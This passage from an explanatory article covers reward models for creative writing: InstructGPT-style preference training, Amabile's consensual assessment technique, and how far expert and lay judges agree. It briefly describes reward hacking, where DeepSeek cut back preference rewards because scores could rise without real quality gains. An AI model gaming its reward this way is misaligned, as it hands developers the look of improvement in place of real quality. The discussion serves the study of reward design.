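# Reward models for creative and open-ended answers, trained on expert rankings

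## What a reward model for creative work is

A reward model is a machine-learning model, trained on the choices of human judges, that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks where no simple rule separates good answers from bad ones. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the language model (the "policy") produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the policy's answers score higher, but whether they are also better depends on how closely the scores match human judgement.

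A reward model for creative work scores stories, jokes, poems, research ideas and arguments. In the strictest version, experts in the field rank a set of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the rankings and train the policy against it. Few systems work this way. Many developers take some or all of their judgements from hired workers, website users or other AI models, and still describe the result as aligned with human preferences.

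### Answers with a key and answers without one

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a policy trained without one. For maths problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the correct answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the policy's code against test cases. The policy earned rewards only for correct results and for keeping to the required format. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

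Such checks take very little compute, so the policy can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows. They cover only the result, which leaves the policy free to find methods that nobody showed it. They are also hard to cheat. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the company's earlier model, gives this as the reason for using rules wherever possible.

A story offers nothing comparable to check. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for automatic judges of fiction, points out that different authors can answer one prompt with different and equally valid stories. So there is no reference answer, and distance from any one good story measures very little. *StoryAlign* (2026) and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), two papers on training models to write stories, attribute the difficulty of designing rewards for writing to this lack of a reference answer. A program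 can confirm that a story has fewer than 800 words and mentions a dog, but it cannot confirm that the ending works. Whether a research idea works is a matter of fact, but finding out may take a year of experiments, which is far too slow for a training loop.

DeepSeek ran into the same limit when the version of its model trained on rules alone did poorly in broader areas such as writing. It therefore added a reward model for general prompts, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. DeepSeek had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in quality.

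### Creativity and insight

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both original and effective, where "effective" means that it fits the task or has some value. The preprint *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) gives an aeroplane made of cinderblocks as an example of something original but useless, and a reinvented wheel as an example of something useful but unoriginal. Some scholars add surprise as a third requirement.

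Kim and Runco also propose a formula. If *O* is originality and *U* is effectiveness (they call it utility), each on a scale from 0 to 1, then creativity is

*C* = *U*^α × *O*^β, with α + β = 1.

Because the two terms multiply, a zero on either one makes the whole score zero, so the cinderblock aeroplane scores zero however original it is. The exponents are weights, which may differ between fields and cultures. Two people who use different weights can agree on how original and how effective every work is and still rank the works differently. The formula is a proposal for scoring and doesn't show that judges think this way.

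For training models on research ideas and arguments, it is more useful to define insight as a property of the answer than as the sudden experience of seeing a solution, which is how psychologists often use the word. An insightful answer shows a knowledgeable reader something true and not obvious. Truth matters here in a way that it does not for a short story, since a claim can be original and well expressed but still wrong. The reader's knowledge matters because an idea that seems new to a lay reader may already be familiar to an expert.

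### Four stories and three experts

An invented example makes the chain easier to follow. The prompt asks for a story of under 800 words about a man who returns a library book forty years late. A language model produces four:

- Story A: the library is now a gym, and the man leaves the book on a shelf of clean towels. Funny, well paced, a little neat.
- Story B: the whole story consists of overdue notices, which grow more personal over the years because the same clerk writes all of them.
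- Story C: a kind young librarian waives the fine and tells the man that it is never too late. Clean prose, no surprises.
- Story D: the book narrates, in fragments and out of order. Inventive, and hard to follow.

Three experts rank the stories from best to worst: a novelist, a university teacher of creative writing and a magazine's fiction editor. Suppose that they agree perfectly on how original and how effective each story is, and differ only in the weights. The novelist weights the two equally, the teacher gives originality 70%, and the editor gives effectiveness 70%. Kim and Runco's formula then produces these scores and ranks:

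| Story | Originality | Effectiveness | Novelist | Teacher | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 (2nd) | 0.68 (3rd) | 0.80 (1st) |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 (1st) | 0.83 (1st) | 0.75 (2nd) |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 (4th) | 0.19 (4th) | 0.47 (4th) |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.51 (3rd) |

Real experts don't do this arithmetic, and the developers see only the rankings. The developers ask for rankings because a score on its own is hard to interpret, while "B is better than A" is clear without a shared reference. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains a reward model on comparisons between pieces of writing, notes that "8/10" is ambiguous unless everyone has the same reference in mind.

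Four stories form six pairs, so each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons and the three experts together supply eighteen. The experts are unanimous on four pairs and split two to one on the other two, A against B and A against D. On average, two experts agree on 78% of comparisons.

The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. Its scores should put B above A, A above D and D above C, with wider gaps where the experts' preference was stronger. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model usually converts each gap into the probability that an expert would prefer one story to the other. The reward model would learn almost nothing from one prompt, but from thousands of prompts with ranked stories it may learn patterns that carry over to stories no expert has seen.

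The purpose of training the reward model is to apply the experts' preferences to new answers. In the last step, the policy receives a new prompt, such as a request for a story about a piano that nobody in the house can play. It produces several attempts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring attempts. No expert reads them, so if the reward model happened to learn from the rankings that unusual formats win, the policy will drift towards stories told in overdue notices, parking tickets and recipes, whether or not the experts would have liked them.

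### The InstructGPT template

The procedure in the example comes almost unchanged from InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to rankings on about 33,000 prompts and trained the policy against it, with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model.

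The labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time.

Two labellers made the same choice in 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A separate group, whom OpenAI had not screened and whose judgements it did not use for training, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%. The reward models came close to these figures. They correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

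The earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) showed how hard it can be to define a correct label. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers on only 46% of summarisation questions and 38% of sentiment questions, against 25% for random guessing. They also warned that a good rating from the same pool of labellers who supplied the training labels proves only that the model has learned to please that pool.

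### Why general preferences leave the creative case open

Many of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model were open-ended. Generation made up 45.6% of them and brainstorming another 11.2%, and one of OpenAI's example prompts is a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. But nobody had the job of judging how good the stories were as stories.

OpenAI chose its contractors mainly for how well they recognised and handled sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. The instructions for final evaluation asked whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and suggested settling close calls by imagining which output one would rather receive from a customer assistant. Contractors were to favour clear answers over rambling ones. These instructions are sensible for a customer assistant, but a contractor who followed them would have good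 reason to rank the predictable Story C above the fragmented Story D, and perhaps above Story B as well. To limit costs, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, so a split like the one between the novelist and the editor would not show up in the data. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to a particular group of labellers working under particular instructions, not to any broader notion of human values.

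Later evidence suggests that rewards of this kind work poorly for creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from the technology company ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tested four conventional reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers had removed answers with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so the remaining texts differed mostly in originality, style and feeling. On average, the models agreed with the human annotators' preference on 52.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. This average may understate how well such models can do, because one of the four was built to score mathematics and the best reached 62.6% on the English pairs. But even 62.6% is a weak signal for training a model to write, and it fits the researchers' interpretation that ordinary preference training mostly teaches a reward model to spot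 mistakes.

### Whose judgements

If general preferences will not do, the labels have to come from somewhere else, and developers have four main sources.

Experts are the most obvious choice and the most expensive. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), a study that worked with writers to design fourteen yes-or-no tests for short stories, counted as experts only people with a formal education in creative writing, traditionally published authors, and university teachers of fiction. Self-published authors did not qualify. The study paid each participant $70 for an hour. If an expert needed ten minutes to read and rank four stories, covering InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts at that rate would cost about $385,000, with only one opinion per prompt. *Beyond Correctness* uses the term "expert" more loosely. Its 11 annotators came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative texts,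 and completed eight hours of training, which makes them better prepared than casual readers but is a weaker qualification than having published a novel.

Crowd workers are paid judges who don't need a track record in the field. InstructGPT's contractors fall into this group, although OpenAI screened and coached them more than most. Fein and colleagues used 46 crowd workers from the United States and Britain for a separate check of their reward model, with 10 to 13 judging each pair of AI-written stories.

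For training, however, Fein and colleagues used 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a shared prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a difference of at least 25% between the two. The winning story was still longer in 65.25% of pairs, so they discarded pairs until winners were no more likely to be longer than shorter. The resulting dataset is a large and cheap record of what one community enjoys. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Both *LitBench* and *StoryAlign* accurately describe these pairs as "human-labeled", although no reader was asked to compare the two stories.

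The fourth source is another AI model. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own DeepSeek-V3. The company queried V3 four times about each pair, randomised the order of the answers, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. *CREward* (2025) applies the idea to creativity in images, training its reward model solely on labels from Gemma-3, an AI model from Google. Human judgements were used only to test the reward model, and its rankings of the images correlated fairly well with those of the human judges.

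## How experts are asked to judge creative work

Developers who hire experts to judge creative work have to decide what to ask them. Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier, and their best-known answer is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982. She designed it for experiments on people, but its rules are also a useful checklist for collecting expert preferences, partly because AI developers break several of them.

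### The consensual assessment technique

Amabile wanted to know how circumstances, such as the promise of a reward, affect people's creativity. Most tests of the time measured differences between individuals, which such an experiment tries to minimise, as Amabile and Pillemer explain in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (2012). So she had participants make something and asked experts how creative the results were. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out the procedure:

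1. The researcher gives all participants the same open-ended task, one that doesn't depend heavily on special skills. In one version they have fifteen minutes, some glue and a pile of coloured paper to make a collage that "makes them feel silly".
2. The researcher recruits judges who know the field and have roughly equal experience of it. For collages, this usually means about ten artists or art students.
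3. The judges work alone. The researcher doesn't train them, give them a definition of creativity or let them confer.
4. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, so that a shared order cannot produce agreement by itself.
5. The judges rate the works against one another and ignore any absolute standard they may hold for the art form.
6. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check that "creative" doesn't simply mean "well made" or "pleasant".
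7. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree. If the reliability of the ratings is at least 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their average becomes each work's score.

Because judges compare the works with one another, a score means little outside the set. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, point out that a poem can score highly among unremarkable poems and much lower among better ones. Likewise, Story B's first place among the library-book stories in the earlier example doesn't show that it is better than the last-placed story from another prompt.

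AI projects depart most from the ban on training and definitions. InstructGPT's contractors followed detailed instructions, and the annotators for *Beyond Correctness* were trained. Hennessey and colleagues argue that such instruction makes it unclear what the judges' agreement means, since it may only show that the instruction worked. This matters a great deal when a project hires novelists to learn what novelists think, but less when a company already knows what it wants from a customer assistant.

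### Consensus as a definition

Amabile defines a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. This goes further than the usual view, which treats agreement between judges as a sign that they are measuring something real. Jeffries (2012) writes in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges' agreement is enough, even if they don't know why a work is creative. Hennessey and colleagues accept that, under this definition, reliable ratings are automatically valid.

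One argument for this view is that objective criteria for creativity may be impossible to state. Hennessey and colleagues compare creativity to physical attractiveness, which people can recognise and agree about without a list of features. Baer and McKool add that the highest honours are already awarded this way, since Nobel committees consult experts rather than award points from a checklist.

Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, defend the technique but don't think that agreement among judges is enough to make the ratings valid. Non-experts might all agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, but nobody would have to accept their judgment. In their view, the ratings are valid because the judges are experts, and only another group of experts can overrule them. They concede that experts can miss work that changes the rules of their field, but such work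 rarely turns up in a creativity study.

Judges can agree and still be influenced by something irrelevant. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some judges received the makers' true ages, some received reversed ages and some received no information. Judges who were given ages gave higher ratings, yet agreement was high in all three groups. Taken literally, the consensus definition implies that giving judges an age, true or false, makes a collage more creative. It is more sensible to conclude that judges should know as little as possible about where a work came from, which means hiding the models' names when they compare AI models.

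### How researchers apply the technique

Without disputing the basic idea, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) argue in *A Scattered CAT* that researchers apply it so inconsistently, and often report their methods in so little detail, that the results are hard to compare or repeat. One study used two judges for 439 engineering designs, while another used 134 for two mobile-phone products. Rating scales run from three points to ten, often with no reason given. In one dataset, each judge appears to have rated 3,564 responses. Cseh and Jeffries know of no study of how many works a judge can compare at a time, although the technique depends on judges comparing works with one another.

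They also warn that a large panel can make agreement look better than it is. The formula that Amabile originally used shows why. If *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' ratings, then

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If any two judges barely agree, with *r* = 0.1, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.25, but a panel of 21, the largest in Amabile's 1982 studies, reaches 0.70 and passes the test. The figure describes the panel's average and is little guide to the reliability of any one member. This matters for reward models because developers often buy only one opinion per comparison, and a single novelist's verdict may be unreliable even when the average over ten novelists is dependable.

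### Who counts as an expert

If expert agreement defines creativity, judgments of creativity depend on who counts as an expert. Amabile's standard for expertise loosened over the years. Hennessey and colleagues ask that judges know the field well enough to have formed their own implicit criteria, and that they be at least as expert as the people whose work they judge. Judges need not have produced admired work themselves. By this standard, both children and adults can judge paper collages, but far fewer people can judge work in physics.

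Kaufman and Baer define expertise more strictly. They cite research suggesting that people need about ten years in a field to make a substantial contribution, and they expect an expert to have recognised standing, like an artist whose work has hung in galleries and museums. They also think expertise is narrow. A haiku specialist may judge sonnets poorly, and a Pulitzer jury may be the wrong panel for poems by nine-year-olds. For some products, it isn't obvious whose expertise counts. The right judges of a car commercial might be advertisers, manufacturers, filmmakers or prospective buyers, who could all want different things from it.

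Because experts are scarce and expensive, Kaufman and Baer propose "quasi-experts" as a compromise. These are people with more experience than novices but no recognised standing, such as students on a master's programme in art. The published authors who took part in *Art or Artifice?* would probably pass as full experts, while participants who qualified only through a creative-writing education are closer to quasi-experts. Gifted student writers' ratings of poems and stories have matched experts' ratings fairly well, but Cseh and Jeffries cite research in which quasi-experts were adequate substitutes in writing and not in engineering design. Kaufman and Baer therefore want researchers to show, field by field, that quasi-experts' ratings resemble those of experts.

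It may also be possible to teach novices to imitate experts. Kaufman and Baer describe a small experiment in which five people with graduate training in psychology studied drawings alongside experts' ratings of them. They then rated 20 new drawings, and their ratings were similar to those of a panel of five artists. A reward model learns from expert judgments in much the same way. Kaufman and Baer's main doubt is whether someone trained this way to judge poems could go on to judge short stories, which they think unlikely, and the same doubt applies to reward models.

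### What each format yields and costs

Amabile's early studies favoured five-point scales, although she also tried rankings and sorting works into low, medium and high. The format largely determines how many comparisons a developer gets for a given amount of reading. A set of *n* works contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four stories give 6 pairs and ten give 45.

| Format | Pairs decided, 4 stories | Pairs decided, 10 stories | Readings needed, 10 stories |
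|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 6, minus ties | 45, minus ties | 10 |
| Pairwise comparisons, a new judge for each pair | 6 | 45 | 90 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 45 | 10, plus rereading |
| Best and worst only | 5 | 17 | 10, plus rereading |

Numerical scores are quick to give, and they are the only format here that shows how far apart two works are. But ten stories scored on a five-point scale must produce ties unless judges use fractions, and Baer and McKool say few do. Judges also use scales differently. Cseh and Jeffries quote an example in which one judge always scores two points higher than the other. Changing format later can also cause problems. When a story-writing benchmark switched its AI judges from 0-to-10 scores to pairwise comparisons, the research institute Epoch AI had to freeze the data on its *Lech Mazur Writing* page, which tracks the benchmark, because the old and new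 results could not be combined.

Pairwise comparisons are simpler for judges, who don't have to keep ten stories in mind. Developers can also divide the pairs among many judges and leave some pairs out. But they learn very little from each answer, because it doesn't show whether the winner was much better or only slightly better, or whether both stories were bad. To turn the results into an overall ranking, developers need a further calculation, such as the Elo system used for chess players. *Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, warns that Elo can produce inconsistent rankings of language models.

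Another worry is that comparisons reward attractive style over substance. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports that when questions have true answers, rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. This offers some reassurance, but no one can run the same check on short stories, which have no true answers and whose style is part of what judges are supposed to assess.

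An expert who ranks ten stories supplies 45 pairs, but these are not 45 separate judgements. An efficient sorting method can put ten stories in order with at most 22 comparisons, and the other pairs follow by logic. If B beats A and A beats D, then B must beat D. One mistake can also spread to many pairs, so an expert who misreads the best story and puts it last gets nine pairs wrong. Ranking also forces experts to choose between stories they find equally good, and these choices are probably least meaningful in the middle of a long list.

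Asking experts for only the best and worst works spares them from ranking the ones in between. With *n* works, the two choices determine the order of 2*n* − 3 pairs. That is five of the six pairs for four stories, but only 17 of the 45 for ten, so a developer with ten stories would do better to split them into smaller sets. Even with four stories, the missing pair can matter. In the library-book example, the novelist and the teacher both put Story B first and Story C last, so their answers would be identical, and the data would not record their only disagreement, which is over whether A is better than D.

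Writing down reasons adds to the expert's work, but the reasons can show why a story lost, including causes unrelated to creativity, such as a misread prompt. The consensual assessment technique does not use written reasons, and Baer and McKool insist that researchers should not ask judges to explain or defend their ratings. A judge who must justify a choice could plausibly favour qualities that are easy to name. Experts can also show their preferences by editing a draft, and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) builds its writing rewards from edits.

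### Hemingway-bench

Surge AI combines several of these formats in Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard for AI writing. The only account of the method comes from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells expert judgements and training data to AI developers. It describes supplying expert raters and blind side-by-side evaluations as its core work, so evidence that automatic graders fail also promotes its services.

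Surge says its judges included professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, all with strong records on its platform as both writers and evaluators. The prompts ranged from bedtime stories and emails to landlords to verse in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. The judges made over 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons of answers. They scored each answer overall and assessed it on eight sub-dimensions: implicit intent (what the user wanted without saying so), creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour. They also explained their choices in writing.

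This protocol breaks Amabile's rules by giving the judges criteria and asking for reasons. That is defensible, since an email to a landlord must serve a practical purpose as well as be creative. It is less clear that professional writers are the right experts for every prompt. One prompt is for a radio advertisement for a grocery delivery service, which raises the same question as Kaufman and Baer's car commercial. More seriously, Surge doesn't report how many judges it used or how closely they agreed. Amabile's technique requires a measure of agreement before the ratings are averaged.

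In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard with a rating of 1118 (range 1097 to 1139). The ranges of all the models in second to twelfth place overlapped, so their order is uncertain.

Surge contrasts Hemingway-bench with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a leaderboard with an AI judge. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, grades the 96 pieces against a rubric, then judges pairwise match-ups.

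The main example on Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* page is a request for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. The page prints two models' answers in full. The one by Kimi K2 Instruct, a Chinese model, begins by likening time to a hound circling a tree, and soon describes the roses on a housecoat as faded to "the color of old guilt". The one by Google's Gemini 3 Flash begins with a mother filling the car with towels and unwanted advice.

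Several experts judged the pair, and all preferred Gemini's story. One counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of Kimi's story and called it "excessive to the point of parody". The same judge said the story was barely coherent and continued for years past college, although the user had asked about the start of college. Gemini's story also uses metaphors (responsibility is "freedom wearing sensible shoes"), so the experts were not objecting to metaphor itself.

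EQ-Bench's grader chose Kimi's story and preferred it on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and instruction following, where the expert had found serious faults. The two exceptions were avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload", so the grader penalized the excess but gave it too little weight to change the result. Kimi K2 Instruct ranked second on EQ-Bench when Surge wrote its account. On Hemingway-bench in August 2026, it ranked 33rd out of 35.

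A single example chosen by Surge can't show how common such errors are. More broadly, Surge claims that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than tossing a coin. But "as little as" suggests that this is the lowest of several figures, and Surge doesn't say how many comparisons it is based on. A coin would do that badly about one time in ten over 100 comparisons, but almost never over 1,000. The figure also applies to only one grader, built on a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

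## How far experts agree with each other and with ordinary readers

If two novelists regularly disagree about which of two stories is better, a reward model that gives each story a single score can't match both of them, however many comparisons its developers buy. Disagreement among judges therefore limits how accurate a reward model can be. Whether experts agree with lay readers also affects whom developers should ask, because lay readers cost much less but may want something different from a story.

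### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of verdicts on which two judges coincide. It flatters judges who are guessing, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Kappa corrects for this. If *p* is raw agreement and *c* is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

In the library-book example, two experts agreed on 78% of comparisons on average. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is 0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56.

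Chance agreement rises when most verdicts go the same way. Two editors who each approve 90% of the stories they read would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. This matters for the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, the set of fourteen yes-or-no tests introduced in *Art or Artifice?*. Ten experts applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. If nearly every story passes a particular test, its kappa can be low even though the experts rarely disagree, so it is better to look at each test's kappa than at one average.

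Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For numerical ratings, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the works:

intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + variance from judges and chance).

A kappa or intraclass correlation of 1 means that every judge gives a work the same rating, and 0 means that the ratings contain no information about the work. When judges choose between two options, kappa is nearly the same quantity as the intraclass correlation for a single judge, so rough comparisons between them are reasonable.

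Researchers often report the reliability of a panel's average instead of a single judge's. The formula from the previous section, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, converts one into the other: if *k* judges each have reliability *r*, their average has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If one judge has a reliability of 0.3, then 30% of the variance in the ratings reflects something all the judges respond to and 70% is peculiar to that judge. Adding up the ratings of ten such judges makes the shared part ten times as large, which multiplies its variance by 100. The peculiar parts partly cancel, so their variance grows only tenfold. The shared variance is now 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the rest is 10 × 0.7 = 7, so the combined rating has a reliability of 30/37, or 0.81, even though each judge's reliability is still 0.3.

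The formula also works in reverse. If a panel of *k* judges has reliability *R*, one judge has reliability *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). This makes it possible to compare studies with panels of different sizes.

### How closely experts agree

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets to rate 205 poems by college students. The students had ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a haiku about science fiction. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) reported a similar study of short stories in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*. The stories were also written in ten minutes, under the title "2305" or "Execution", and the experts were ten published writers, most of whom had a master's degree in creative writing or a doctorate in English. In both studies, 106 other college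 students also rated the work.

The table compares these panels with HANNA, a collection of stories rated by crowd workers. The HANNA figure, an average over six criteria, comes from *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse.

| Judges | Works | Judges per work | Panel reliability | Implied for one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
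| Published poets | Poems | 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Published writers | Stories | 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Students | Poems | 106 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Students | Stories | 106 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Crowd workers (HANNA) | Stories | 3 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

A single expert is much more reliable than a single student, even though the student panels look at least as reliable as the expert panels. It would take about eleven students to match one fiction writer, or four to match one poet. Even a single poet's reliability is close to the 0.3 in the worked example, so if a developer pays one poet to judge each poem, the labels will mostly reflect that poet's own preferences and mood.

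In HANNA, the reliability of the crowd workers' ratings as a panel differed widely between criteria. It was 0.56 for complexity but only 0.28 for surprise. At the average level of agreement, a panel would need eleven crowd workers to reach a reliability of 0.70.

More distinguished judges sometimes agree with each other less. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2001 study by Maud Hickey of children's musical compositions. The three composers who served as judges disagreed so much that Hickey couldn't use their ratings, whereas music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. Teachers may have agreed more because they hear a lot of children's music and composers don't. Composers may also disagree because success in their field may depend on having unusual taste. With only three composers, the disagreement could also be due to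 chance.

### What moves the figures

Reliability depends on how much the works vary in quality as well as on the judges. Suppose the judges' quirks contribute a variance of 1. If the quality of the works also has a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.5. If the quality has a variance of only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2 with the same judges. Kaufman, Baer and Cole therefore expect studies with a wider range of creativity to find more agreement, both among judges and between novices and experts.

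Experts in the Torrance study probably agreed more often because its 48 stories combined professional fiction with the output of early chatbots. During policy training, the reward model compares answers from one model to one prompt. These answers tend to be of similar quality, so experts would probably agree about them less often than about the stories in a typical benchmark.

Agreement also depends on the kind of writing. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing benchmark built from professional texts, including contracts and reports as well as fiction and essays. Experts may agree more easily on whether a contract covers what it should than on whether a story is moving, in which case an agreement figure for such a mixture would be a poor guide to fiction.

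Instructions can raise agreement by removing differences in how judges use a scale. In the poetry study, the judges read all the poems twice. They sorted them into low, medium and high, then scored them from 1 to 6, with roughly equal numbers of poems at each level. A judge who follows these instructions can't be unusually generous or give nearly everything a 4.

Even clear criteria don't guarantee agreement. Liu and colleagues gave three annotators a detailed scheme for judging 200 very short stories. In one story, Evan goes to a shop to buy a bicycle, finds he has forgotten his money, and looks for something else he can afford. One annotator gave the story the lowest mark for logic, because a man with no money can't afford anything. Another gave it the highest, assuming Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but still had his everyday cash. Both readings are reasonable. Logic,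 which sounds like the most objective of the four criteria, had the lowest panel reliability, at 0.36, while the other three ranged from 0.58 to 0.67.

Judges may share a standard even if they can't put it into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another. They found that some concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to stay difficult to convey even for much larger models. People still had moderate to high agreement on 76% of these concepts.

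### Experts and students on the same work

The students and the poets ranked the poems very differently. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.22. For short stories, the correlation was 0.71. Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that this is because more students read fiction than poetry, which is plausible, but a comparison of two tasks can't establish it.

Random rating errors explain little of the low correlation for poetry. The standard correction for such errors divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities. For the poems this gives 0.22 / √(0.83 × 0.94), or about 0.25, and for the stories it gives about 0.77. The correction makes little difference because averaging over 106 students had already removed most of the noise. As a group, the students had a consistent view of which poems were creative that differed from the poets' view.

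The students also seem to have rated the poems more generously, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09, but this comparison is doubtful because they may have used a different scale. Their reported average for one poem is 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 6. A simple difference in scale wouldn't affect the correlation.

Few AI projects would collect 106 opinions on each story. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman and colleagues drew 100 random panels of ten students from the fiction study. On average, the panels had a reliability of 0.53, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.56. But that correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.76 across panels, so a developer who hired ten students might get a fair approximation of expert taste or a very poor one, and wouldn't know which without hiring experts to check.

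Quasi-experts did much better. The same researchers recruited 41 of them, including English teachers, trainee teachers and students who did research on creativity, and their average ratings of the stories correlated with the writers' at 0.89. This suggests that developers who can't afford novelists could use quasi-experts, at least to judge short pieces by amateurs. It is less clear that an English teacher could replace a novelist in comparing two good stories.

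### Five-sentence stories by people and models

Experts and lay readers can disagree about whether human or AI stories are better overall, as well as about individual stories. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of about five sentences that contained three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Judges rated the stories' creativity on a five-point scale. The two experts rated the human stories higher, with an average of 3.58 against 2.33 for the AI stories, while the 96 lay judges rated the AI stories higher, with an average of 3.65 against 2.45.

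The researchers then looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from that of other stories written from the same words. Lay judges rated such stories lower and preferred stories with more distinct words. The AI stories were longer, had more complex sentences, and tended to repeat themes and phrases, such as "In the heart of the", which appeared 33 times.

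The two experts were graduate students in psychology with experience of creative writing, so they were quasi-experts at best. Each rated all 431 stories, whereas the lay judges rated about 14 each, which gave five ratings for each of 273 stories. A reader may be charmed by a story element, such as a magical letter in a bustling city, the first time it appears, but would be tired of it by the fiftieth. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how much they read for the study rather than what they knew beforehand.

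The experts may also have marked down the AI stories because they disliked AI writing on principle. All the judges had to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each story, and the experts were right 94% of the time. But the lay judges were right 81% of the time and still preferred the AI stories.

### Imitations of fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) give the most detailed comparison of expert and lay preferences. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Three writers imitated each author, and each earned $75 per excerpt. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed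 account of the required content.

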